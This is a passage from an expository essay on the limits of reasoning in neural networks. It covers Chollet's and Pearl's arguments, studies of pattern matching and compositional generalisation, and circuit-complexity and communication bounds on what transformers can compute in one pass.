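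The surviving claim is that a model cannot put together a new program when none of its stored ones fits. Chollet's recent statements focus on this claim. In *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, a 2026 interview in Fast Company Middle East, he says that models contain many abstractions and more knowledge than a person, but are very poor at recombining them in new situations. This position is more modest than his 2017 one and easier to test.

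### How far reasoning has to reach

To illustrate extreme generalisation, Chollet compares two ways of landing a rocket on the moon. A deep network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, while people can work out a physical theory and succeed within a few attempts.

Yet the physical theory is also a function fitted to data. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two masses as Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant that physicists estimated from measurements. The law works for rockets, even though the evidence for it came from planets, moons and falling objects, because its form is right. Finding that form took centuries of observation, and the comparison with the network's training launches leaves those observations out. Premise 3 is correct that a good abstraction has to work on cases unlike the examples, but the law of gravitation shows that a function with fitted parameters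 can do this.

A rule can come from reasoning even if it doesn't hold at every distance from the data. Newton's law of gravitation gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, but people don't conclude from this that Newton was only matching patterns.

Another weakness is that "near" and "far" are ambiguous. The expressions 70 + 31 and LXX + XXXI are the same sum, but they are far apart as strings of characters. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet distinguishes abstraction that detects measurable similarity, which deep learning does well, from abstraction that finds the same structure beneath different appearances. If a network's early layers removed the differences in notation, a sum that was far from the training examples on the page would be close to them in the later layers. Bonnasse-Gahot's results with image classifiers suggest that this can happen.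 In that case, premise 2 is about distance inside the network and premise 3 is about distance on the page, so the conclusion no longer follows.

### Pearl's three levels of causation

Pearl's version of the argument is more precise, because it does not depend on distance at all. He sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation:

- **Association:** if we see that X is 1, how likely is it that Y is 1? This is the ordinary conditional probability, P(Y = 1 | X = 1).
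- **Intervention:** if somebody sets X to 1, how likely is it that Y is 1? Pearl writes this as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).
- **Counterfactual:** given what actually happened, what would Y have been if X had been different?

We generally cannot use data from one level to answer questions at a higher level unless we add assumptions about what causes what. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie placed the machine learning of the time on the level of association.

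Two lamps on a panel are enough to show the difference between association and intervention. Lamps X and Y are both on (1) half the time and both off (0) the other half. The wiring could follow either of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What sets X | A coin toss | X copies Y |
| What sets Y | Y copies X | A coin toss |
| Both lamps off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both lamps on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
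| Y is on when we see X on | 1 | 1 |
| Y is on when we switch X on by hand | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows what happens when X = 1 replaces whatever normally sets X and everything else stays the same. In Model A, Y still copies X, so Y always comes on. In Model B, a coin flip still determines Y, so Y comes on half the time. Without this change, the two models produce identical records, so a system trained only to predict those records has no basis for choosing between 1 and 0.5 as the probability that Y comes on, however many it is trained on.

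Interventional data can likewise leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose a trial gives a drug to randomly chosen patients, and half the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep ill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The recovery rates are the same in both cases. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case but not in the second, and the trial results cannot show which case is true.

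These results are mathematically proven, but they are about data, so they apply equally to a person who has only watched the lamps. People can learn more because they can flip a switch or ask an electrician. Pearl's argument therefore counts against neural networks only if networks have no access to similar information.

### What texts and experiments add

The text used to train language models can include information about interventions. It might mention, for example, that an engineer switched on X by hand and Y came on every time, which would support Model A. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, a conversation with Mackenzie (2023), Pearl accepted that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" for such systems, because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

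Pearl tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from his book. A captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire and a prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first soldier had held fire? To answer, we keep the captain's signal, change only what the first soldier does, and work out the rest. The second soldier still fires, so the prisoner still dies. ChatGPT began with remarks about the danger of shooting people, but after several prompts it gave an answer that Pearl graded A+. He still denied that it had a causal model. He expected it to need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure, though he does not describe trying one. The puzzle had been in print for five years, so ChatGPT may have partly recalled the correct answer from a text.

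The same doubt affects other early successes. Amit Sharma, a causality researcher at Microsoft, recalls in Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* that he expected language models to fail because they learn only from observations. He asked one whether smoking causes lung cancer and then whether lung cancer causes smoking, and was surprised when it got both right. But both answers are widely available in print. Sharma went on to test a wide range of tasks with Kıcıman, Ness and others. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reports that the models produced correct causal arguments with high probability. It is described as a behavioural study, and it leaves open how the models arrived at the arguments. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that language models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but not his theory of causation. That seems right, because the theory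 still explains why a model trained only on tables of measurements would be unable to tell cause from effect.

Systems can also intervene for themselves. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move wins more often than another. In his view, it cannot infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or about the effect of doing two things together when it has only tried each separately. The objection holds for a program that only keeps a table of results. A network that judges moves by their features can estimate the value of an untried move, but whether the estimate is right again depends on what the network computes. The point about combined actions is stronger. Two drugs can each be safe alone and dangerous together, and a person or machine that doesn't know how they work cannot learn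 this from records of separate use. In an interview with the software company causaLens about what supplies that knowledge, Pearl described a causal model as a compact encoding that can generate answers to a whole class of questions.

The unfamiliar video games mentioned earlier, which make up the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, test this directly. Players have to work out causes and effects by pressing buttons and seeing what happens. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Chollet said that a rapid rise would be real progress, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September the ARC Prize Foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" reported 62.7 per cent for that model on the foundation's standard setup, which counts as considerable progress by Chollet's criterion. He had also warned that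 the causal models needed for these games are far simpler than people's mental models, so even a perfect score would not show human-level ability.

### Darwiche's doubts and what came after

In 2017 Darwiche asked more questions than he made predictions, but his expectations were clear enough to check against later results. He doubted that deep learning could answer school science questions as well as a competent pupil of about thirteen. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that their system Aristo, which relied heavily on language models, scored above 90 per cent on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in an exam for that age group. Darwiche also wrote that the translation systems of the day would "fail miserably" on the tests that early researchers had used, such as translating a sentence into Russian and back. Current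 language models do this well for ordinary prose.

He considered it unknown whether a single function could play competitive Go without search. Within months, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) largely answered the question. Its network was rated 3,055 when choosing moves without looking ahead, while the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144 with search. So a compact function for strong Go exists, and training can find it. But the training examples came from games the network played with search, and with search the same program was rated 5,185. A gap of more than 2,000 points means the weaker player almost never wins.

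Chollet's 2017 essay predicted that even with millions of product descriptions paired with their source code, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and write the program. Language models now do this routinely for programs of modest size, although they were trained on much broader data than the pairs in his example.

Darwiche's framework can accommodate all of this, because he held that deep learning's successes reveal more about the tasks than about the networks. If a network passes a science examination, perhaps the examination needed less reasoning than people thought. This reply is fair when someone can identify the shortcut the network used, as with the rulers in the skin-lesion photographs. But if the same reply can be given after every success, no evidence could count against it. His other concern has held up better. Fitted functions are approximations, and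 he asked how acceptable they would be for tasks with little tolerance for error.

The argument leaves open several questions that only proofs and experiments can answer. One is whether any choice of parameters lets a transformer compute a given rule on inputs of every length, and another is whether training would find those parameters from a realistic number of examples. Researchers also need to establish whether a trained system can recombine what it has learned or relies on many partial shortcuts, and how many trials it needs to work out causes in an unfamiliar environment. The answers can differ between tasks, so a network that has learned to carry digits correctly may still be unable to plan a route around a closed road.

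## Pattern matching and where it stops working

Critics often say that neural networks only match patterns, but few define the phrase, which makes the claim hard to test. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) offer an exact definition, under which a system matches patterns when it generalises only by swapping parts of an input that the data show to be interchangeable. Researchers can use this definition to work out, before training, which new inputs such a system could handle.

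### Interchangeable fragments

The definition covers tasks with a fixed number of input tokens and one output token. Choose some positions in the input and call the tokens there a fragment. The remaining tokens are its context. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if the training data meet two conditions:

- Both fragments appear together with the same context at least k times, each time with a different context.
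- In every such shared context, they lead to the same output.

A learner can then swap one fragment for the other in any input. The coverage of the data is the training inputs plus every input reachable from them through a chain of such swaps.

Suppose each input names a person, a relation and a question. Anna's mother, Ben's teacher and Dan's boss are all the same woman, Carla, but her name appears nowhere in the data. Answering takes two steps, since one has to identify the woman and then look up a fact about her. The training data are four examples:

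| Person | Relation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | mother | city | Leeds |
| Ben | teacher | city | Leeds |
| Anna | mother | pet | cat |
| Dan | boss | job | nurse |

Let k be 1. "Anna, mother" and "Ben, teacher" both give Leeds in the context "city", so they are equivalent. Replacing "Anna, mother" with "Ben, teacher" in the third row gives "Ben, teacher, pet" and the correct answer, cat. That input is inside coverage even though it isn't in the table.

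"Ben, teacher, job" is outside coverage. The right answer is nurse, and the table has one example that depends on who Ben's teacher is and another that depends on Carla's job. But "Dan, boss" shares no context with the other pairs, so no swap leads from it to "Ben, teacher". A person with only these four rows couldn't work out the answer either. One more row, giving Leeds for "Dan, boss, city", would supply the link.

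The number k sets how much evidence a swap requires. A single shared answer may be a coincidence, since two different women can live in Leeds. If k is 2, "Ben, teacher, pet" is no longer covered unless the two pairs also agree on a second question in the data.

### Training on random tables

Chang and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-2, a transformer design from 2019, from scratch. Their basic task had the same two steps as the Carla example. A function f₁ turned the first two tokens into a hidden intermediate token, and a function f₂ combined this with the third token to give the output. Both functions were random tables over 50 tokens, so the network could not use arithmetic, word meanings or any other regularity. The network had 96 million parameters and was trained on 10,000 of the 125,000 possible inputs.

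For each test input, the researchers found the largest k at which it was still covered, where k is the number of shared contexts required as evidence. With only 5,000 training examples, every new combination of familiar steps was covered at k = 1, which would have been enough for an ideal learner that trusted a single shared context. The real network needed more evidence. Its accuracy rose with k, and inputs with little evidence improved late, even in very long training. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate expected from guessing, through 50,000 passes over the data.

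The failure outside coverage is weaker evidence about networks than it seems, because those test inputs depended on random table entries that never occurred in training. No learner could have done much better than guess. The slow progress inside coverage is more informative, since the data there contained the evidence. Chang and colleagues suggest that this slow progress may help explain why language models do badly on rare facts, which appear in few contexts.

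They also found that pairs with the same intermediate token produced similar activations partway through the network, and that these clustered more tightly where k was higher. When they replaced these activations with those from a pair with a different intermediate token, the output tended to change accordingly. The network had in effect formed an internal representation of Carla, which is a modest form of abstraction.

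### How much data swapping needs

Chang and colleagues also proved how the amount of data must grow with the number of tokens, n. For coverage to include every new combination of familiar steps, the number of training examples N must be roughly n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

This ignores logarithmic factors and assumes random sampling and groups of similar size. A rough version of the argument runs as follows:

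1. There are n² possible pairs and about n intermediate tokens, so about n pairs lead to each one.
2. If the data contain N of the n³ possible inputs, a given pair appears with a given third token with probability p = N/n³.
3. Two pairs therefore share about np² contexts on average. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)^k.
4. Each pair needs at least one partner among the n pairs in its group, so n(np²)^k must be about 1 or more.
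5. Solving for p gives n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k), and multiplying by n³ gives N = n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

The full proof uses results about random graphs to show that once every pair has a partner, the whole group is very likely to be connected. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. For k = 2, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data required by almost five. For k of 2 or more, Chang and colleagues also proved that a somewhat smaller dataset will very probably be insufficient for some tasks of this kind, so the estimate cannot be improved much.

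To check the exponent, they looked for the smallest training set with which a network reached 99 per cent on new combinations soon after it had fitted its training data. They repeated this for 50 to 200 tokens, three sizes of network and two harder tasks:

| Parameters | Two steps | Two parallel steps, then a third | Three steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
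| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |

The theorem applies only to the two-step task, and all three of those results fall between 2 and 2.5. The result for Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward and does not use attention, also falls in that range. Chang and colleagues tested Mamba on at most 100 tokens because training became unstable beyond that.

The paper describes the exponents as unchanged by size, although the middle column fits that description slightly less well. But the paper measured each threshold only to within 25 per cent, over a fourfold range of tokens, and this alone could shift an exponent by about 0.2. The experiment is too coarse to confirm the formula closely, but it does show that a network more than twenty times larger still needed data to grow at about the same rate.

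### One variable, two paths

Another task exposed a different weakness. The second token affected the output twice, once through f₁ and once directly through f₂. In the Carla example, the question might be what present to buy, where the answer depends on both who the woman is and whether she is a mother or a teacher. "Anna, mother" and "Ben, teacher" still both lead to Carla, but they are no longer interchangeable. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity.

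On the ordinary two-step task with 50 tokens, the network went from failure to complete success at around 20,000 examples. On the two-path task, it still fell short with 50,000 examples, most of the available combinations. Neither the largest GPT-2 nor Mamba solved the problem. After 36,000 passes over the data, one network reached 96 per cent, but it had formed separate representations of Carla as a mother and Carla as a teacher instead of a single one. Judged by its behaviour, this network nearly succeeds, but its mechanism is more fragmented than one would expect from its score.

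The fragmentation is partly a result of how the task is designed. Because f₂ is random, knowing the right present for Carla as a mother doesn't help predict the right present for Carla as a teacher, so a learner that sees only final answers gains nothing by recognising that the mother and the teacher are the same woman. In ordinary life, much of what we know about a person in one role also applies in another. Chang and colleagues suspect that path ambiguity contributes to language models' trouble with planning, but they did not test this.

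Chain of thought fixed some of these problems. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to write the intermediate token before the answer, the exponent for three steps fell from about 2.6 to about 1.8, and the amount of data needed grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps. The Carla table shows why this helps. If the second row's answer is "Carla, Leeds" and the fourth row's is "Carla, nurse", a learner can connect Ben's teacher with the job of nurse. Accuracy on the two-path task also improved, but it remained imperfect under conditions where networks solved the ordinary task perfectly. Every training example also gave these networks the correct intermediate token, whereas a reasoning model usually has to find useful steps itself.

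*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in small transformers trained to apply sequences of simple operations to strings, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Networks trained only on final outputs scored close to zero on new sequences, but roughly 80 per cent when the training data included, for every test sequence, a different sequence with the same overall effect. Networks that wrote out each intermediate result did far better, though they were less accurate when operations appeared in positions where they had been rare in training.

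### Other ways to generalise

Chang and colleagues used random tables to rule out other ways of generalising, and they name two. A network might learn a general property of a function. For example, if it has learned that order does not matter in addition, it can answer 5 + 3 after seeing 3 + 5. Or it might reuse one operation in several places, as a loop does when it adds numbers column by column. Neither is possible with two unrelated random tables, so the experiments measure the limits of swapping but do not show what networks can do when a task has more structure.

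Some known failures of language models look like failures of swapping. A model that has learned from text that B is a parent of A may be unable to say that A is a child of B. Text that states the fact in one direction provides no shared contexts for the other, so a learner that only swaps has no basis for the answer. A learner that had the general rule relating "parent" to "child" could answer without those contexts.

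A system that succeeds reliably outside coverage must be doing more than pattern matching. Success inside coverage is ambiguous, because a system that follows a rule also gets those cases right. Testing for this is not yet practical with large language models, because their training data are vast and often secret, and Chang and colleagues have not yet extended the definition of coverage to inputs of varying length.

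### Making sense of nonsense

People also use "pattern matching" much more broadly. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, argue that critics underestimate what it can do. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a text with invented strings but kept the word order, the grammatical endings and small words such as "the" and "with". They asked language models to translate the result into English. Given a surrounding passage of similar nonsense, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

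One passage explained that American federal law overrides state law. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the argument almost point by point, but used labels on cigarettes as the example instead of labels on hearing aids. The passage came from a published paper, so the model may have been trained on it. To rule this out, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tested a sports report on the day it was published. Gemini recognised that the report was about American football and recovered the phrase "88 receptions for 884 yards", in which only the numbers and small words had been left unchanged. It also named the wrong teams and described years of mediocrity as steady growth.

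A third text was a post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. Given a version with nonsense words, OpenAI's o3 produced a question about the flavour enhancer MSG. When "Netherlands" replaced one of the nonsense words, the model produced a question about Dutch smoked beef that otherwise followed the original closely. The clue changed how o3 interpreted words throughout the passage, which would be hard to explain if it were retrieving a stored text or translating each word separately.

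These results are illustrations, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas have not yet published their full experiment. Their rough measure compares the overall meaning of the original and the translation for 150 passages. A fluent story on the right topic could score well on it while getting the facts wrong, as the sports report partly did. It would help to know how an unrelated football story scores against the same original.

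Even so, this ability goes beyond pattern matching in Chang and colleagues' sense. "Dwushed" had not appeared in any earlier context, so no swap based on observed evidence could reach a sentence containing it. The model has to treat the string as a placeholder and infer its meaning from the surrounding text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain this with a theory from linguistics in which a language consists of patterns at many levels, from fixed idioms such as "kick the bucket" to templates such as "someone gave someone something". Each template allows many meanings, but combining several can narrow them to very few.

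They add that human thought works similarly. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet people often mistake 798 for an odd one. An earlier commentary, *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025), makes the converse point that children use language well before they can explicitly judge its structure. On this view, people manage rigorous logic largely by using tools such as written numerals, diagrams and language itself. There is strong evidence that everyday reasoning is uneven. It is less clear that pattern matching explains mathematics once people have notation, because they still have to apply the rules correctly to unfamiliar arrangements of symbols.

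### Extrapolation guided by context

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) takes a position between the critics and the enthusiasts of language models. It rejects the description of these models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues for systems that string together likely words without any grasp of their meaning. The paper's counterexample is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a language model completes with 12. The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model must have used the two examples, in which each sum is one too high.

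On one account, called context-directed extrapolation, the prompt determines which regularities from the training data are relevant, and the model extends them to the new case. For example, models can complete a repeated sequence of random tokens, which they could not have memorised, but they do it less well when the tokens were rare in training. The skill works on new sequences but still depends on the training data. The account also explains failures on familiar problems phrased in unfamiliar words, because the training data offer less to extrapolate from.

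Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude that models can explain and classify familiar material but cannot apply a procedure to a truly new problem. Most of their evidence comes from GPT-4 and older systems, but they extend the conclusion to the early reasoning models, arguing that chains of thought only guide the same extrapolation more effectively.

The account fits the Dutch food example well, since one word of context redirected the whole translation. But it sets no limit in advance, so it can explain any success or failure after the fact. Coverage does give a definite boundary for tasks where researchers can compute it. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues claim more than their argument supports when they call these abilities predictable and controllable, because prediction would require some measure of how far extrapolation reaches.

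### Opposites or a scale

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues think, in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), that no sharp line separates pattern matching from abstraction. They described invented languages to several models without examples, and chose rules that conflicted with common patterns in ordinary text. For every rule, at least one model's output clearly moved towards what the instructions required, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues present these early results as proof that some abstraction exists in such models, but do not claim that the models reason or understand as people do. They also point out that if regularities at any level of abstraction count as patterns, nearly everything is pattern matching.

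In that broad sense, pattern matching and reasoning cannot be opposites, and saying that a model "only matches patterns" rules out very little. Pattern matching in Chang and colleagues' sense does have a limit, but it is only one way of generalising, and a single network may use several. Swapping can also produce abstraction, as the internal stand-in for Carla shows.

Sums of three numbers show the difference between a learner that only swaps interchangeable parts and one that carries out the school method of addition. The pairs 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 both make 7, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the total when a third number is added. The swapping learner can discover this from enough examples and then answer many sums it has never seen. The learner using the school method also treats the two pairs as the same. But if a sum includes a number that never occurred in the training data,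 the swapping learner has no evidence about what that number can be swapped with, while the school method still works.

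## What a neural network can represent

An architecture's expressivity is the range of functions it can compute under some setting of its parameters. A network can follow the school method of addition, for example, only if some setting implements that method. If a proof shows that no setting can perform a task, then no training run can produce a network that performs it. Proving that a suitable setting exists is a weaker result, because training may never find it.

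### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known result on expressivity is the universal approximation theorem. It guarantees that for any continuous function f of d real numbers, any closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any error ε > 0, some network g with one hidden layer of sufficiently many ReLU units satisfies |g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K. Mathematicians proved the first versions in the late 1980s for S-shaped units, and later extended the result to almost any unit whose activation function is not a polynomial.

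The idea of the proof is simple for a single input. To approximate x² between −3 and 3, we can divide the interval into m equal pieces and join the points on the curve at the ends of each piece with a straight line. Each ReLU unit adds one change of slope, so m units are enough. The largest error is 9/m², which is 0.01 for 30 units and 0.0001 for 300.

The theorem guarantees only that some number of units is enough, and that number can be enormous. There are 2^(2^100) functions that map a string of 100 binary digits to yes or no, because each of the 2^100 strings can have either answer. An architecture with W parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16W) settings, so it can represent all of these functions only if W is at least 2^100/16, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Far smaller networks can compute addition and most other functions that people care about, because those functions have structure, but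 the theorem doesn't take that structure into account.

The theorem also gives no guarantee outside K, where the network for x² continues in a straight line while the curve bends away from it. Widening K extends the good fit but requires more units, and the network still diverges from x² outside the wider interval. The number of inputs, d, is fixed as well, whereas a text can have ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Finally, the theorem does not show that gradient descent will find suitable parameters.

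The theorem alone does not show that a large enough network can reason, though defenders of neural networks sometimes cite it as evidence that such a network can do anything. With enough terms, a polynomial can also come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded interval, and nobody concludes from this that polynomials reason. A network that interpolates between stored values also resembles Block's table of conversations, which gives right answers without a general procedure.

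The theorem also does not support some critics' claim that networks can only approximate functions, and only within a bounded region. It gives no guarantee outside K, but that does not prove that networks fail there. The network fitted to |x| stays accurate at any distance from its data, and the two-unit formula for carrying a digit is exact.

### One pass through a transformer

A theory of language models has to account for how one set of parameters handles inputs of any length. Most of the results come from comparing transformers with circuits, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys them. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each take some bits and output one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures the time the circuit needs if every gate works as soon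 as its inputs are ready.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n. The gates are NOT, AND, OR and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and a gate can have any number of inputs. The argument that a single pass through a transformer stays inside this class goes as follows:

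1. A transformer has the same number of layers, L, however long the text is.
2. Within a layer, every position computes its new list of numbers at the same time, using only the lists from the layer below. No position waits for its neighbour.
3. The work in one layer consists of multiplications, exponentials, sums over the n positions and a division. If each number has on the order of log n bits, majority gates can do all of this in a fixed number of levels.
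4. The whole pass therefore fits in L times that number of levels. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the bound for transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The result depends on that assumption and on the kind of attention. Softmax attention, which real models use, gives every available position some weight. Theorists also study two simpler versions. In average-hard attention, as *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) defines it, a position divides its attention equally among the positions with the highest score. In unique hard attention it picks just one. Kolaitis and Sengupta list these ceilings for one pass, where AC0 is TC0 without the majority gates:

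| Attention | Bits per number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax or average-hard | On the order of log n | TC0 |
| Softmax or average-hard | Fixed | AC0 |
| Unique hard | Any | AC0 |

Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, so strictly speaking the second row applies to them. It implies that on long enough inputs they cannot determine whether a string contains more ones than zeros, a task proved to lie outside AC0. This is because an even average over n positions needs weights of 1/n, which a fixed number of bits cannot express once n is large enough. At practical lengths this limit matters little, and the first row is the better guide. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, and when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on the majority task in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, the models learned it and stayed accurate on longer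 strings than they had trained on.

TC0 includes sorting and the addition, multiplication and division of whole numbers of any length, so the TC0 bound does not explain a model's mistakes in long multiplication.

### Five shuffled objects

Five objects start in a row, in the order ABCDE. The instructions are to swap the objects in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The row becomes CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA. The order of the instructions matters, because reversing the first two would leave A in third place instead of fifth.

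Tracking a light switch is easier than tracking the order of five objects as they are swapped. The switch's final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and majority gates can count all the flips at once, though training a transformer to do so is hard. Five objects have 120 possible orders, and knowing how often each swap occurs is not enough to determine the final one.

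A circuit can still be faster than following the list from the top, because it can merge all the neighbouring pairs at the same time. Any two neighbouring swaps combine into one rearrangement, and any two neighbouring rearrangements combine into another. A list of 1,024 swaps shrinks to 512 rearrangements, then 256, and reaches a single one after ten rounds. The circuit's depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of such depth can solve with polynomially many gates of at most two inputs each.

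Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. In 1989 David Barrington showed that tracking five shuffled objects is as hard as anything in NC1, so if TC0's fixed-depth circuits could do it, the two classes would be the same. With four objects, the problem reduces to a few stages of counting and stays inside TC0. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses the shuffling task as its test case because of the five-object result and because every other task in the same family can be rewritten as one about shuffled objects.

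Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) conclude in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the right final order for every list of swaps in a single pass. The same limit applies to evaluating logical formulas of any length, and to following a chess game when each move names only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Mamba is limited in the same way, even though it keeps a running summary of the text. In their experiments, neither transformers nor Mamba-style models learned the ordering task with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network learned it with one.

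The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model must fail, and that length may be very large. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) describes transformers that can track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the 120 orders, if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. These transformers merge instructions in pairs, much as above. If each round of merging took one layer, 20 layers would be enough for about a million swaps. The paper's construction needs more layers, but the number still grows logarithmically. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect general method in one pass, but it is poor evidence about whether a model can track fifty swaps.

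### Looking up two facts in a row

The circuit bounds rest on an unproven conjecture and describe inputs of unlimited length. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, found a limit that needs no conjecture and applies to inputs of a definite size. It concerns prompts that list n facts of one kind ("the mother of John is Helen") and n facts of another ("Helen is a doctor"), then ask for the profession of John's mother. To answer, the model must compute f(g(x)), where g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession.

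Suppose a transformer has one attention layer with H heads, which are copies of the attention step that run side by side. Each head outputs d numbers, and each number has p bits. Then the layer cannot answer every such question correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof involves three hypothetical people. Faye knows the table f, Grace knows the table g, and Xavier knows x and has to give the answer. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

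1. Grace's messages cost nothing, so she may as well tell Xavier the value of g(x). He still knows nothing about f.
2. Faye does not know g(x), so she cannot tell which entry he needs. There are nⁿ possible tables f, and it takes n log₂ n bits to tell them all apart.
3. If she sends fewer bits, two different tables must produce the same message. They differ in at least one entry, and if that entry is the one Xavier needs, he cannot always be right.
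4. An attention layer works like this conversation. The output of a head is a weighted sum of lists divided by the total weight. Faye's part of the prompt contributes d numbers to the sum and one number to the total, or (d + 1)p bits per head.

With the head sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020 (H = 96 and d = 128), and p = 16, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144. n log₂ n passes this figure when n is about 14,350, so the theorem does not apply below roughly 14,000 facts of each kind. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few to hold that many facts. In the theorem's statement, d is the "embedding dimension", which usually means the full width of the network, but in the definitions and the proof it is the output width of a head. Using GPT-3's full width of 12,288 would incorrectly give a limit near 950,000.

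Above the limit, the network must get some answers wrong, but not necessarily most of them. When f is a random table, the share of wrong answers is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R is the amount by which n log₂ n exceeds H(d + 1)p. This lower bound is about 10 per cent at n = 20,000 and never exceeds a third, however large n becomes.

In a network with only one layer, an attention head at John's position must select which tokens to attend to before the network has computed that his mother is Helen. A second layer removes this difficulty, because the first can retrieve "Helen" and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues accept that their bound does not hold for more than one layer. They suspect that deeper networks share the weakness, but support this only with what they call anecdotal evidence from a few prompts.

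### Longer chains and deeper networks

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to any fixed number of layers, again without relying on an unproven conjecture. Their task chains L lookups, and every lookup after the first also needs a number from the question. For example, one might ask for Anna's second child, that child's third employer and that employer's first address. The prompt gives the tables in the reverse of the order the model needs, followed by the question. Each position in a language model can read only what comes before it, so the parts of the network that process the tables cannot use the question.

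Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers cannot do this task if Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. A small network with one more layer can do it easily. Extra width is a poor substitute for that layer, because the width would have to grow as a power of n.

The formula places almost no limit on actual models. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. With the head sizes above, Hdp is 196,608, so the theorem applies only to prompts of more than 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. The proof shows that depth matters in principle, but experiments are needed to find the point at which it starts to matter for real networks. The extra number in each lookup also seems important to the proof. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that a similar bound for plain chains, such as the mother of the teacher of the boss, still appears to be unproven.

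Chains of inference, which are closer to everyday reasoning, raise the same issue. The task is to decide whether some sequence of one-step inferences from a given list leads from a premise to a conclusion. Peng and colleagues point out that a single pass through a transformer needs only about log n bits of working memory. If another widely held conjecture is true, that is too little memory for this kind of search, and no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do the task for lists of every size. They add that the obstacle appears only when the chain is longer than about log n steps.

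### What written steps add

All these limits apply to a model that answers in one pass. A model tracking the shuffled objects can instead write CBADE after the first swap, CBEDA after the second and so on. Each new line depends only on the previous line and one instruction, so it takes a small, fixed amount of work, and the number of passes grows with the number of swaps. Chen and colleagues' chain of L lookups likewise becomes easy for a single-layer model that writes L intermediate results.

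How much a model gains depends on how many steps it writes. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, which mostly assume precision on the order of log n:

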